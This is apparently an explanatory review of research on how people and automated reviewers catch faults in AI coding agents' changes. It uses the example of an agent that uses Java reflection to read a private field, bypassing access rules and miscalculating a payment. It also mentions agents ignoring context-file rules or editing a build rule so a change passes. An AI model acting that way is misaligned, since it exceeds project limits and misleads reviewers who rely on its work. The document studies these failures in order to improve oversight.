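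A call to `setAccessible(true)` isn't a careless slip, but none of the four causes requires intent to evade the rule. The agent may write the call because it is likely to clear an error, because training reinforced the habit, because it learned the pattern from similar code, or because it lacks information about a better method. Evidence of intent would have to come from outside the code, such as a record of the agent acknowledging the rule and planning to hide the violation from a reviewer.

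The code needs the same correction whatever the agent intended. Intent would matter more for how far a reviewer should trust the agent's description of the change.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The Java version of SWE-Gate proposed earlier would measure how often agents use reflection. To find out why, researchers could run its tasks while changing one condition at a time, and record whether the agent called an existing method, added one, widened access or used reflection.

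| Condition to change | Cause it would test | Result if that cause matters |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent edit `Account` as well as `Transfer` | Repair loop | Less reflection and more changes to `Account` |
| Compare a model before and after training on test results | Test rewards | More reflection after training |
| Replace `setAccessible` with an equivalent function that has an unfamiliar name, and document it | Learned examples | Fewer workarounds |
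| Tell the agent about `available()` and explain holds | Missing knowledge | Less reflection |

The logs should record when the agent first uses reflection, because a repair loop can't explain a workaround written before the first compiler error. The training comparison would need a second model trained with a penalty for reflection, since training changes much more than the use of reflection. Testing the two pieces of information in the last row separately would also help. If the name of the method is enough to prevent the workaround, the agent probably hadn't looked for the method. If only the explanation helps, the agent lacked the reason for the boundary.

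Reliably detecting a fall in the use of reflection from 20% of runs to 10% would take about 200 runs per condition, and detecting a fall from 2% to 1% would take about 2,300. Runs cost Kozyrev and colleagues an average of 84 cents each, so even the larger comparison would cost about $4,000 for two conditions, excluding any training.

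## Experiments on human and automated reviewers

When an agent writes a reflection workaround, the reviewer sees only the resulting code, which compiles and passes its tests. Researchers have tested both people and language models in roughly this position. None of the experiments was designed to test reflection, so they show how reviewers handle faults in working code in general.

### Maintainers' verdicts on passing patches

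In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers of Python projects reviewed AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues as if they were ordinary pull requests. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which builds documentation, and one maintains pytest, a testing tool. They judged 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's counts for each model add up to 265 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 appear to be failing patches from a side check, which found that the tests rarely rejected good work.

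The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them who or what had written any patch.

The maintainers accepted only about 68% of the human patches. METR treats this rate as the most any author could expect from these reviewers, and divides every acceptance rate by it. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%.

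On average, the share of patches that passed the tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share the maintainers accepted, or 24.2 points higher after the adjustment. Together, the two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' patches passed the tests and that the maintainers accepted about 23%:

- before the adjustment, 58 − 23 = 35 points;
- after the adjustment, 23 / 0.68 = 34, and 58 − 34 = 24 points.

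By the same figures, the maintainers accepted about 40% of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The size of the adjusted gap is uncertain because the human acceptance rate comes from only 47 patches. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would still leave a gap of about 16 to 29 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones.

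Whether a patch is accepted depends partly on who reviews it. Maintainers accepted only 68% of the changes that their own projects had merged, even though they rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to being mergeable.

#### Reasons for rejection

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't properly solve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor (for example, it was verbose or ignored the project's standards). The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected many of the extra passing patches for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved on quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than Anthropic's models.

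The faulty `Transfer` class would belong in the first category. Reviewers could reject the version that reads both private fields and gets the answer right only for poor quality. METR doesn't report how many of its rejections involved access to private data.

#### What the study leaves open

Each model had a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after feedback. METR therefore doesn't claim that agents can't write mergeable code, and thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers had no automated checks to run during the review, although METR told them the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

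No one seems to have repeated the study with models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may have changed a lot since then. METR found weak evidence that the gap was widening, but the trend was no longer statistically significant when they included only the best model at each date.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR also estimated the length of task, in human working time, at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant the maintainers' approval. These estimates are less reliable than the acceptance rates because most of the benchmark's tasks are of similar length, so METR had to extrapolate.

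The study used the maintainers' verdicts as its standard, so it can't show which faults they missed. It would count a workaround as a good patch if all four maintainers overlooked it.

### Knowing that a model wrote the code

METR hid the authorship of its patches, but reviewers at work often know or suspect that an agent wrote the code. They might be more careful as a result.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. People had written all the code, which came from two open-source projects and dated from before October 2021. In two of the files, the researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool called CodeForgeAI. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw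 it without one.

The eye tracker recorded how long participants' eyes rested on each passage and how far they jumped between stops. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading, and long ones suggest skimming. Participants looked longer at labelled code, but only when it was complicated enough to take some time anyway. The largest difference was on a 25-line passage, where the label added about 15 seconds, or 60%. The jumps were about the same length with and without a label, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time but read no more thoroughly.

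The researchers planted faults in every file but didn't measure how many the participants found. The extra time could have helped participants find more of them, since Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs. But the label also displayed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used the prompt in their review, some by repeatedly comparing it with the code. Some of the extra time may have come from that comparison rather than from distrust of AI.

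The interviews suggest that a label can also change what people look for. Twelve participants said they judged labelled code by different criteria. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. The first group might notice that `Transfer` uses reflection but miss the wrong approval, and the second might do the reverse.

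*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment, in which 111 master's students and 14 professionals chose between two fixes for each of four security flaws. GPT-4o had written one fix and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, and both passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of them. Some then switched to the supposedly human fix, but most ignored the information.

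The participants who switched had learned nothing new about the code. A reviewer who generally distrusts AI might reject a workaround, but might equally reject an ordinary call to `available()`. Iannone and colleagues also found that participants preferred patches that made clear how they fixed the flaw. This preference is sensible, but an agent can also explain a bad change clearly.

### How many known bugs automated reviewers find

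Many agent-written pull requests get no human review, according to repository studies cited in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026). An automated reviewer may be the only reviewer those changes get.

The largest test of such reviewers is CRBugBench, described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026). It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects in five groups of languages, including Java and C#. Each task is a real pull request that contained a bug. In half of them, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, the bug was merged, and the researchers traced a later fix back to the pull request that introduced the bug.

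The reviewing agent gets the repository as it stood at the time, the changed lines, and the pull request's title and description, but it isn't told that there is a bug. It writes a list of findings in order of severity, and three language models vote on whether any of them matches the known bug. The table gives the share of bugs that appeared among each agent's first five findings.

| Model | Bugs a reviewer had caught before the merge | Bugs people found after the merge |
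|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, at an average of $2.97 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, found 47.7%. Every model did worse on the bugs that human reviewers had let through, where help would be most useful.

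These figures measure only whether an agent mentions the known bug. Claude Opus 5 made about six findings per review, and Yang and colleagues didn't score the ones that didn't match that bug. Some may have been real problems and others false alarms. The benchmark also contains only bugs that people eventually found.

#### Accepting or rejecting a patch

An agent that must approve or reject a patch can't hedge with a long list of comments. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 agent-written patches for Django, all of which had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Using a stronger test suite and their own checks, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The models could read the repository and run code, and each reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work a model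 does before it answers.

| Model | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

More effort helped, but even the best setting let through 25 of the 55 wrong patches. For Opus, nearly all the improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort, Opus approved 18 of the 90 patches without producing any reasoning, and six of those were wrong.

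How much such a reviewer helps depends on what share of the patches it receives are wrong. Shen and colleagues found that about 17% of the Django patches that pass the original tests fail the stronger ones. At that rate, 167 of 1,000 such patches would be wrong. Opus at medium effort would accept about 79 of those and 785 of the 833 correct ones, so 9% of the accepted patches would be wrong, compared with 17% before review.

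Actual performance may be better than this, because the stronger tests can be too strict. Another run of Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether each issue required the behaviour that its failing test checked. Its answer was yes for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and no for 32, so many of the apparent mistakes could be reasonable approvals. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, which builds an automated review system, although the results are unfavourable to such systems.

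Opus had probably seen many of the official fixes in training, which also complicates the results. Given only the text of an issue, it reproduced about two-thirds of the official fix's new lines on average. Reviews that drew on this memory accepted more of the wrong patches, perhaps because the patches in those reviews were harder to judge. Opus would not have this memory when reviewing a company's private code.

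### Bugs that automated reviewers miss

Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to find out which factors make a bug harder for agents to catch, holding the others constant. The model gives odds ratios, which multiply the odds of finding a bug. The last column shows how each ratio would change an agent's chance of finding a bug if that chance were otherwise 50%.

| Feature of the bug or pull request | Odds ratio | A 50% chance becomes |
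|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is severe | 1.91 | 66% |
| The pull request mixes more kinds of change | 0.80 | 44% |
| The change is larger (by one standard deviation) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The pull request fixes a bug instead of adding a feature | 0.52 | 34% |
| The bug affects usability instead of function | 0.45 | 31% |

The change to `Transfer` is small, which should make it easier to review, and the changed lines include the `setAccessible` call. But they don't show that approving a payment of 90 is wrong. To see that, the reviewer has to open `Account`, which the pull request didn't touch, and notice that the class subtracts holds.

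Across six leading models, the agents opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs, reported a finding about that file in 80%, and correctly identified the bug in 56%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in about 8% of their steps. Running `Transfer` on an account with a hold would expose the mistake, but the agent would have to think of testing such an account.

Comments can also mislead an automated reviewer. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the code contained a faulty condition, but a comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. Every model approved the code. An agent that writes `Transfer` might well describe it as checking that the account has enough money, and a reviewing agent could likewise accept that description.

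Agents' bug detection also fell by up to 25.5% on 800 further tasks from two large private repositories at one company. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46% in the open-source tasks. That difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop. The rest may be due to the specialised knowledge such code requires.

Human reviewers were better at catching maintainability bugs, with odds 2.7 times those of the agents, while agents were better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. This comparison probably understates the human contribution to design, because the researchers removed review comments about style, naming and refactoring when they built the benchmark. They would probably also have removed a reviewer's request to replace reflection with a public method, unless it also pointed out a bug.

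Shen and colleagues' instructions had a similar effect, because they allowed the models to comment on style and complexity but not to reject a patch for either. A version of `Transfer` that used reflection and gave the right answers should therefore have passed. Neither experiment can show how well an automated reviewer would enforce an access rule if asked to.

### People working from an automated review

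A team can use both human reviewers and agents. Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench with equal numbers of bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge and bugs that they missed. Claude Opus 5 found 64.2% of the missed bugs, so the human reviewers and the model together would have caught 50% + 0.5 × 64.2% = 82.1% of all the bugs in the benchmark.

This assumes that the human reviewers would have found the same bugs after reading the agent's comments. Yang and colleagues themselves cite an experiment that gives reason to doubt it.

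In that experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small Java and Python programs in which the researchers had planted problems. Some were functional bugs, but most concerned structure, documentation or poor choices of implementation. In one Java program, for instance, the researchers replaced an efficient way of building text with a slower one that gave the same result. The developers worked under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each:

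- no automated review;
- a review that GPT-4 had written;
- a review that listed every planted problem, which the researchers had prepared and presented as automated.

Developers reported an average of 11.8 issues when they started from GPT-4's review, compared with 7.7 without it. But they found no more of the planted problems, with a median of 50% in both conditions, and the review didn't save them time. Two outside developers rated the extra issues GPT-4 had raised as less serious than the planted problems.

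GPT-4's reviews already covered 42% of the planted problems on average, so the developers who started from them added few more. These developers tended to comment on the places GPT-4 had mentioned. Across all reviews, they commented on 371 different lines, while developers working alone commented on 484.

The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Compared with no review, GPT-4's reviews could have halved the odds of finding a planted problem, doubled them, or had any effect in between. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the reviewers in CRBugBench. When the supplied review listed every planted problem, developers kept nearly all of those comments, so a good automated review can improve the final one. But people may stop looking for problems it missed. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the human reviewer has finished, so that it doesn't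 steer the reviewer's attention.

Developers may not like that arrangement. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar in which developers generally preferred a tool that gave its review at the start to one that waited for questions. Their preference depended on how well they knew the code base and on the severity of the pull request.

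### What a reviewer needs to know

A reviewer who doesn't know that `setAccessible(true)` turns off an access check has little reason to question that line. The developer in the forum story submitted reflective code without being familiar with reflection, and a reviewer who is also unfamiliar with it could approve the code.

A reviewer who knows only the feature can ask why the code uses it but can't judge the answer. The author might reply that a transfer requires the account's balance, which sounds reasonable. The reviewer has to know about holds to see the mistake.

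Even then, the author could correct the figure by reading `hold` through reflection too. A reviewer who knows about `available()` can ask for a one-line replacement instead, but one who doesn't may accept the longer version or suggest making the fields public. If no suitable method exists, the reviewer needs to know who owns the class and could add one.

None of the experiments tested these kinds of knowledge separately. METR's maintainers presumably knew their projects' classes and public methods well, but METR didn't compare them with reviewers who lacked that knowledge. Khojah and colleagues removed code that depended on other files, and Tufano and colleagues chose programs that any experienced developer could understand. To catch some of Tufano's planted problems, reviewers had to know a better way to write the code, as they do with a reflection workaround, but the better way was in the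 language's standard library rather than in a particular project.

CRBugBench comes closest to testing knowledge of the owning class, since agents were much worse at finding bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines. That category also includes bugs that appear only at runtime or depend on outside libraries, so it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing one class. The benchmark scores agents on identifying the bug and gives no extra credit for proposing the right public method.

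Human and automated reviewers may well lack different parts of this knowledge. Current models can explain `setAccessible` but may not look up what a hold means in a particular bank's program, while the maintainer of `Account` knows about holds but may never have used reflection. Researchers could test this by giving both groups the same reflective patch, with and without an explanation of reflection, the source of `Account`, and a note about `available()`. They would also need to include justified uses of reflection, since otherwise a reviewer who objected to every reflective call would get a perfect score.

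## Pull-request records and developers' accounts of review

Experiments set the conditions of a review in advance. To study review in ordinary projects, researchers have used the public records of GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, and developers' own accounts. Neither source includes a count of reflection workarounds. Both cover the review of agents' code in general, and only some of that review is about design.

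### How AIDev identifies agents' work

Most of the studies of pull-request records use a dataset from *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It contains 932,791 pull requests by five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) and ends on August 1, 2025. A curated subset adds comments, reviews and the changed lines for 33,596 pull requests from repositories that more than 100 GitHub users have starred (bookmarked).

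GitHub doesn't record whether a person or an agent wrote a line, so AIDev identifies agents' work by the traces it leaves. Codex, Copilot and Cursor put their names in the branch name, Devin and Copilot have their own accounts, and Claude Code adds a co-author line to the pull request's description. AIDev misses any agents' work without these traces. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, checked 325 merged pull requests by reading their commits. The agent alone had made the substantive changes in 67% of them, an agent and a person in 22%, and a person alone in 6%. The rest were unclear.

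Codex opened 65% of the pull requests in the curated part, so averages mostly describe Codex. The models behind all five agents date from 2025, so today's models may have quite different rejection rates.

### Why projects reject agents' changes

Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, analysed all 33,596 pull requests. Projects had merged 71% of them, or 51% when Codex's pull requests are excluded. They merged 84% of documentation changes, but 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. Unmerged changes tended to be larger, and each failed automated check lowered the odds of a merge by about 15%.

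Those figures don't explain individual decisions, so Ehsani and colleagues also read a sample of 600 unmerged pull requests. Two other teams did similar work. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, 2026) inspected 717 pull requests, 353 of them rejected, from projects with at least 500 stars. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (*Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, 2026) read 306 unmerged bug fixes by every agent except Codex.

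| Reason | Ehsani and colleagues (600) | Peralta and colleagues (353) | Abujadallah and colleagues (306) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None visible, or no real human involvement | 228 (38%) | 117 (33%) | 151 (49%) |
| Duplicate, replaced, inactive or similar | 142 (24%), duplicates only | 110 (31%) | 71 (23%) |
| Failed automated checks | 99 (17%) | Part of 126 (36%) for all agent failures | 21 (7%) |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 (6%) | Part of the same 126 | 19 (6%) |
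| Wrong approach | No such category | No such category | 8 (3%) |

Of the three studies, only the one by Abujadallah and colleagues has a category for a wrong approach, and it accounts for 3% of the rejected fixes. They used the label when someone had solved the problem in another way, as when a maintainer told Copilot that he "went a different way", so the figure isn't a count of bad designs. They attributed one more rejection to architecture, but in that case a change in the project's own architecture had made the fix outdated.

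The 3% is also a minimum, because half of the rejected fixes have no recorded reason. If all of those had taken the wrong approach, the share would be 52%. The labels are also uncertain, since the first two readers disagreed on 93 of the 306 fixes and a third reader helped settle them. METR's maintainers, who had to give a reason for each rejection, often cited poor quality.

A rejection therefore doesn't prove that the code was bad. Some projects automatically close any pull request that has been inactive for a set time, sometimes as little as a week. In 23 of the 306 cases the agent failed, for example because its session died. Peralta and colleagues describe a Copilot pull request to Microsoft's Aspire project that went through long discussion and several revisions but ended without a merge, so its final status doesn't reflect that work.

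### What a merge shows

Peralta and colleagues also inspected 364 merged pull requests and found no sign in 79% of them that a reviewer had requested or made a change. In 8% the agent revised its work after feedback, and in another 8% a reviewer added commits. These changes mostly concerned missing tests, the configuration of automated checks or the project's conventions, and seldom the code's main function. The agents differed greatly, with no visible feedback on 165 of 167 Codex merges, compared with 11 of 49 for Copilot.

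*The Quiet Contributions* (Hasan, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) covers pull requests that received no comments, which made up 70% of the 7,191 Python pull requests in the curated part of AIDev. The researchers ran analysis tools on each project before and after 4,762 such changes. The number of quality warnings rose in 31% of cases and fell in 10%.

They conclude that code quality doesn't explain which silent changes projects accept. That conclusion is a little too strong for Codex, which wrote 4,557 of these changes. Warnings rose in 47% of its rejected changes but only 30% of its accepted ones, so quality seems to have been somewhat related to acceptance, although projects still merged many changes that added warnings.

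When a pull request has no review comments, it may be that nobody read it, or that someone read it and was satisfied. The developer who started the agent may also have merged the result. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that facts about the submitter predicted merges better than any other group of features, for both agents and people. It also found that each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7% for human pull requests and lowered them by 2.8% for agent pull requests. Trust in the submitter already mattered before agents existed. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a 2014 study of 659,501 pull requests, which found that a contributor's earlier contact with the project raised acceptance more than including tests did.

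A merge can therefore reflect trust in a person more than inspection of the code. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) likewise found that agents whose bug fixes were accepted more often or faster didn't consistently write better code.

The evidence above does not show that merged agent code is worse than merged human code. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by humans in Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely.

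### How long merged code survives

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab tested whether developers rewrite agents' code soon after merging it, as they might if it were badly designed. They tracked 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 AIDev repositories until someone changed or deleted each line, or until the end of 2025, which gave every line at least five months. With every pull request weighted equally, developers had modified 28% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human ones. Within the same repository, an agent's line was about 17% less likely than a human's to be modified at any given moment. Most of the difference came from Copilot and Codex, while Devin's code lasted about as long as human code.

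The result depends on whether the researchers count by line or by pull request. In their invented example, one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone soon reformats, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. Developers have then modified 91% of the lines, but the code from only 1% of the pull requests. When the researchers weighted every line in their actual data equally, the difference between agents and people was no longer statistically significant.

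*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports 88 analyses that the same researchers ran with different measurement choices. The direction of the result was almost always the same for Copilot and the other closely supervised agents, but it was less consistent for Devin. In comparisons across repositories, 15 of 22 analyses found that Devin's code was modified sooner than human code when each line counted as independent evidence. But a single commit can change thousands of lines in one repository, and once the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 found a difference, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random.

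Long survival is weak evidence of good design. The reflective `Transfer` class could stay unchanged for years because nobody knew that it depended on a private field, while a well-designed class might change within a week because the project added a feature to it.

### Comments about code outside the change

A reviewer who caught the problem in `Transfer` would probably tell the author to call `available()`, which is in a file the pull request didn't touch. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers make this kind of comment. In one case, an agent changed documentation on evaluating data, and the reviewer pointed to an existing function that was the more common way to do it.

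Farrag used software to compare the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests with the contents of each repository before the change. The pull requests came from 2,034 repositories and dated from December 2024 to September 2026, much more recent than AIDev's. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something that already existed outside the change. The odds of this rose by 35% for each tenfold increase in the number of code files in the repository. Farrag also estimated how often names matched by accident, which is more likely in larger repositories, and found that this didn't explain the increase.

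Human pull requests in 1,845 of the same repositories showed a similar pattern, with no clear sign that agents needed more of these pointers. The true share is probably above 6.5%, because the software misses many references, such as when a reviewer writes that the class already has a method for this but doesn't name it. The figure also doesn't measure how often reviewers should have pointed to an existing method and didn't.

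### Why studies of the same records disagree

Studies of AIDev have reported that projects accept agents' pull requests both more and less often than human ones. The mix of projects alone can reverse a comparison, as in this invented example:

| | Human pull requests merged | Agents' pull requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 95 of 100 (95%) | 810 of 900 (90%) |
| Project B | 540 of 900 (60%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
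| Both projects | 635 of 1,000 (64%) | 860 of 1,000 (86%) |

Agents can have a lower merge rate than humans in every project but a higher one overall, if most of their pull requests go to projects that accept nearly everything. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found such a reversal in code that configures servers and cloud services. Projects merged pull requests with undisclosed agent involvement 8.5 percentage points more often than human ones overall, but 4.0 points less often when compared within the same repositories.

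Merge rates also depend on which pull requests a study includes. Copilot's rate is 43% in the data of Ehsani and colleagues, who included pull requests that were still open and so couldn't yet count as merged. It is 59% among the closed pull requests that Peralta and colleagues selected, and 69% among the closed Python ones that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected up to November 2025. Devin's rates in the same three studies are 54%, 54% and 38%, so Copilot's rate is lower than Devin's in the first study and much higher in the third.

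Results can also depend on how a study defines "reviewed". In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a different collection of GitHub projects. In 40% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

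In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests in this collection had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human pull requests. AIDev ends in August 2025, so its many unreviewed merges may reflect a short period when developers were first trying these agents.

### What practitioners say about review

Agarwal and colleagues concluded that their records showed what was changing but not why, so they turned to practitioners' written accounts. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then built a causal theory by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links between them.

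According to the theory, the problem starts when agents produce code faster than people can review it, which leads reviewers to skim or lose motivation. Tidy code makes this worse because it looks safe. One practitioner said, "Plausible violations are harder to catch than obvious ones". Shallow review leaves the team with less understanding of its own code, which makes the next review harder. In `Transfer`, tidy code would hide the wrong figure better than it would hide the reflection, since a call to `setAccessible` looks odd to an experienced Java programmer.

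Other links in the theory have the opposite effect. Some reviewers distrust AI-written code, read it more closely and improve their skills. Automated reviewers can take over routine checks and leave people more time for architecture. A policy that requires human approval only for risky changes can shorten the wait for everything else. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a team's expertise and review process determine whether agents help or harm.

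Practitioners make these claims, and the researchers haven't tested them. Early adopters and companies that sell review tools write a lot of this material, and language models may have written some of it.

For *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, recruited through open-source projects and LinkedIn. Of these, 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Most (58%) reported a moderate or significant increase in the number of pull requests they had to review, and 26% called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

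The survey also asked whether respondents would accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its automated checks. For a refactoring that was supposed to leave behaviour unchanged, 52% said they probably would if a person had written it, but only 20% if AI had. This was the largest gap among eight kinds of change. The question about AI always came second and was worded slightly differently, so the researchers treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of authorship.

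Some respondents said review was working well. About a fifth applied the same entry criteria to every pull request. Of the 195 who gave a usable answer about how communication had changed, 48 said that it had changed little or that reviews were efficient when a trusted person took responsibility for the code. One said some experienced developers submitted very well-prepared AI-assisted pull requests. Others had an AI model review the code first so that they could concentrate on design.

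### Accounts compared with records

The survey suggests one explanation for the rejections that have no recorded reason. Asked what would make them postpone or skip an AI-written pull request, 65% of respondents chose a vague or generic description and 46% chose unfamiliar code without context. A reviewer who skips a pull request leaves no comment, and the project may eventually close it as inactive. Some rejections that researchers attributed to inactivity could therefore be judgements about the submission's quality.

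Reviewers say they demand tests, explanations and a named owner, but most merges in the records went through without a visible request. This is probably partly because the two sources count different things. The survey counts each reviewer once, while a few developers who merge many of their own Codex changes can dominate a dataset of pull requests. Reviewers may also describe stricter habits than they keep.

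Findings also conflict on whether review is getting better or worse. Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer changes were being merged without review, but they cite another study in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' code over time and commented less. Both findings could be right if more changes are now reviewed but each change gets less attention.

### When the submitter cannot explain the code

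The developer in the forum report had submitted reflective code that he didn't fully understand. Many reviewers in the survey wouldn't have started a detailed review of it. If they suspected a low-effort AI submission from a newcomer, 56% would first ask the person to demonstrate understanding, and only 17% would treat it like any other submission. One respondent wouldn't consider a change ready for review if "no human can explain or maintain it". Rahman, Alam and colleagues cite a study that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories, and 74% of those policies required human involvement.

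Rahman, Alam and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work left to a reviewer when the submitter hasn't explained, checked or taken responsibility for a change. With `Transfer`, that work would include finding out what a hold is. If a person had written the code, the reviewer could ask them, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that for an agent's code there may be nobody to ask, because no human formed the intention behind it.

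A polished description no longer shows that the submitter understands the change, since the agent can write the description too. Survey respondents put more weight on how a newcomer behaves during the review, and 82% rated a professional response to initial feedback as highly or extremely influential. But a submitter who doesn't understand the code could paste in the agent's answers, so the reviewer can't rely on the answers alone.

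The survey didn't test whether people who can explain their code submit fewer faults. But the project will still need someone who understands the code after the merge, and it may have no one if the submitter never understood it and the reviewer relied on the tests.

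## Written conventions and automatic checks

A team can guard against the reflection in `Transfer` without relying on a reviewer to notice it. It can forbid reflection in a context file, have an analysis tool warn about it, make the build fail, or set up the program so that Java refuses the access. The written rule is the easiest of these for an agent to ignore, and Java's refusal is the hardest. The table applies each defence to the original `Transfer`, which reads `balance` by reflection and approves a payment of 90 from an account with 70 to spend.

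| Defence | How it can catch `Transfer` | How it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a context file | The agent reads it and calls `available()` instead | The agent ignores it, and nothing reports the violation |
| Static-analysis warning | A tool flags the `setAccessible` line | Nobody acts on the warning |
| Failing build | The project can't merge the change | The agent finds a route that the rule doesn't cover, or edits the rule |
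| Run-time refusal | `setAccessible` throws an exception | `Transfer` and `Account` share a module, or no test runs the line |

None of the four verifies the amount, so they would all allow a version that compared the payment with the result of a public `getBalance()`.

No one seems to have measured how much any of these defences reduces reflection in agents' code. The tools' documentation describes what their rules detect, and the experiments concern other project rules.

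### A sentence in a context file

The bank's AGENTS.md could include this rule: "Do not call `setAccessible` outside `bank.json`. Use the class's public methods, and ask if none fits." The rule names a call that anyone can search for. By contrast, SEI's advice to avoid reflection "when it is feasible" would leave the agent to decide what is feasible.

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* summarises several studies of whether agents follow context files. One found that agents follow explicit instructions well but don't benefit from overviews of the repository. In another, the most helpful rules were prohibitions, such as "do not refactor unrelated code". These findings suggest that a ban on `setAccessible` could work. However, a third study found that agents follow instructions less well as a session goes on, and an agent may not run into the access error until late in a session. Other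 controlled studies found that context files raised costs and did little or nothing for task success.

Stating a rule is no guarantee either, since agents in SWE-Shield still broke many constraints after receiving them.

#### Rules that were broken from the start

The same paper, from November 2026, reports a study of 184 rules in the context files of 115 open-source projects. Each rule restricts which parts of a program may import which others, or which libraries they may use. A language model picked the rules out of 1,645 candidate sentences and translated them into lists of folders and forbidden imports. A researcher reviewed every translation, and a program then checked each project's code against its rules.

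The code already broke 33 of the rules (18%) on the day they were written. In 26 of those cases, all the offending imports were older than the project's first context file. One rule banned a Go library from "business code" that imported it 107 times. Another banned a user-interface library that the team was "actively removing", and the number of forbidden imports later fell from 132 to 74. Many of these rules seem to describe an architecture that the team wants but doesn't yet have.

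An agent in such a project reads a rule and many examples of code that breaks it. The researchers don't know which the agent will follow, and suggest an experiment to find out. If the bank already had a dozen calls to `setAccessible`, its context file should list them as exceptions or mark them for removal.

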